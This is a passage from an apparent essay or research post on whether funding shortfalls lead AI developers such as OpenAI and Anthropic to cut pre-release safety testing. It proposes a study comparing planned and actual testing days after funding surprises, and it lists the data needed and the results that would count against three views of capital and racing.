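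OpenAI wasn't short of cash. Forlini reports that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, so its cash would last almost three years at that rate. It had received $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted, and the missing $9 billion would have covered about ten weeks of spending. That shortfall could embarrass the company and hurt its 2027 share offering, but it needn't have forced anyone to cut a safety test.

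The two companies differed in more than their funding. Landymore (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that investors were unhappy with OpenAI's opaque accounts and its $13.5 billion operating loss in one quarter. In September, OpenAI had told them that its annualized revenue would be almost $20 billion lower than it had said a month earlier. One investor in both companies said that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI", so Anthropic's success may have caused some of OpenAI's trouble. Anthropic is therefore a poor example of how OpenAI would have fared with better funding.

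GPT-6.2's reception came too late to have started the funding problem, though it may have made the problem worse. OpenAI had already lowered its price in late October, and *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described the shortfall on November 2. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that sales grew 50% between the second and third quarters, so the stall is too recent to have affected much research. Models that OpenAI starts in 2027 will be better evidence, particularly if somebody records how long the company tests them.

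### A study that could be done

Most of what such a study needs already exists inside the companies:

| Data | What to record | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing days | planned and actual dates for each tester, how close the version was to the final one, hours of expert work | METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers, the developers |
| Compute shares | chips used each month for capability research, safety research and customers | the developers, their cloud suppliers |
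| Board papers | each proposed launch date, each change to it and the reasons given | the developers |
| Funding | amounts sought, promised and received, with dates, and the cash left | the developers, their investors, company filings |

The main difficulty is getting access, but it may be possible. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The FTC obtained internal documents for its study of cloud partnerships, although it could publish little from them. Researchers could publish averages and keep the documents confidential. They should also collect documents written before the study began, because executives may choose their stated reasons more carefully once they know outsiders will read them.

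The best comparison is between a developer's testing plan before a funding surprise and the testing it does afterwards. Suppose OpenAI plans 20 days of outside testing for a model, then raises much less than it hoped and allows only 14. Over the same weeks, Anthropic plans 20 days for its own model and allows 18. OpenAI cut six days and Anthropic cut two, so the estimated effect of the shortfall is a loss of four days. Each model is compared with its own plan, so it doesn't matter that some models need longer tests than others.

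A surprise change in funding is useful only if its cause is unrelated to the model. An investor who withdraws because of losses on property would be ideal, but one who withdraws after seeing a disappointing preview would spoil the comparison. For listed companies, which now include Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta, researchers could use withdrawals from mutual funds, as Dong and colleagues did. Those withdrawals may only slightly move the share prices of such large companies, so the method might work better for the smaller developers listed in Hong Kong.

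Comparing plans with outcomes would also require fewer models. If changes of plan have a standard deviation of three days, half that of the testing times, about 32 models would be enough to detect an effect of three days. The five American developers made 17 major releases in 2025, so the study would take about two years if enough surprises happened. Researchers should also check whether a developer's closest competitors change their plans when it raises unexpected money. Otherwise the study, like the regression, would not measure the effect of one company's money on another.

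The researchers should decide beforehand which results would count against each position:

- **Capital accelerates racing.** This position is in trouble if unexpected money leaves testing times within three days of the plan, both at the developer that receives it and at its closest rivals, and if safety's share of computing doesn't fall.
- **The expected prize drives racing.** On this view, launch dates should move when a rival announces a model or when forecasts of AGI change. If they move after funding surprises instead, while rivals and forecasts stay the same, capital has an effect of its own.
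- **Plentiful capital dampens racing.** A developer with less than a year of cash should cut its tests after a shortfall and restore them once it has raised the money. If it does neither, lack of money wasn't what made it hurry.
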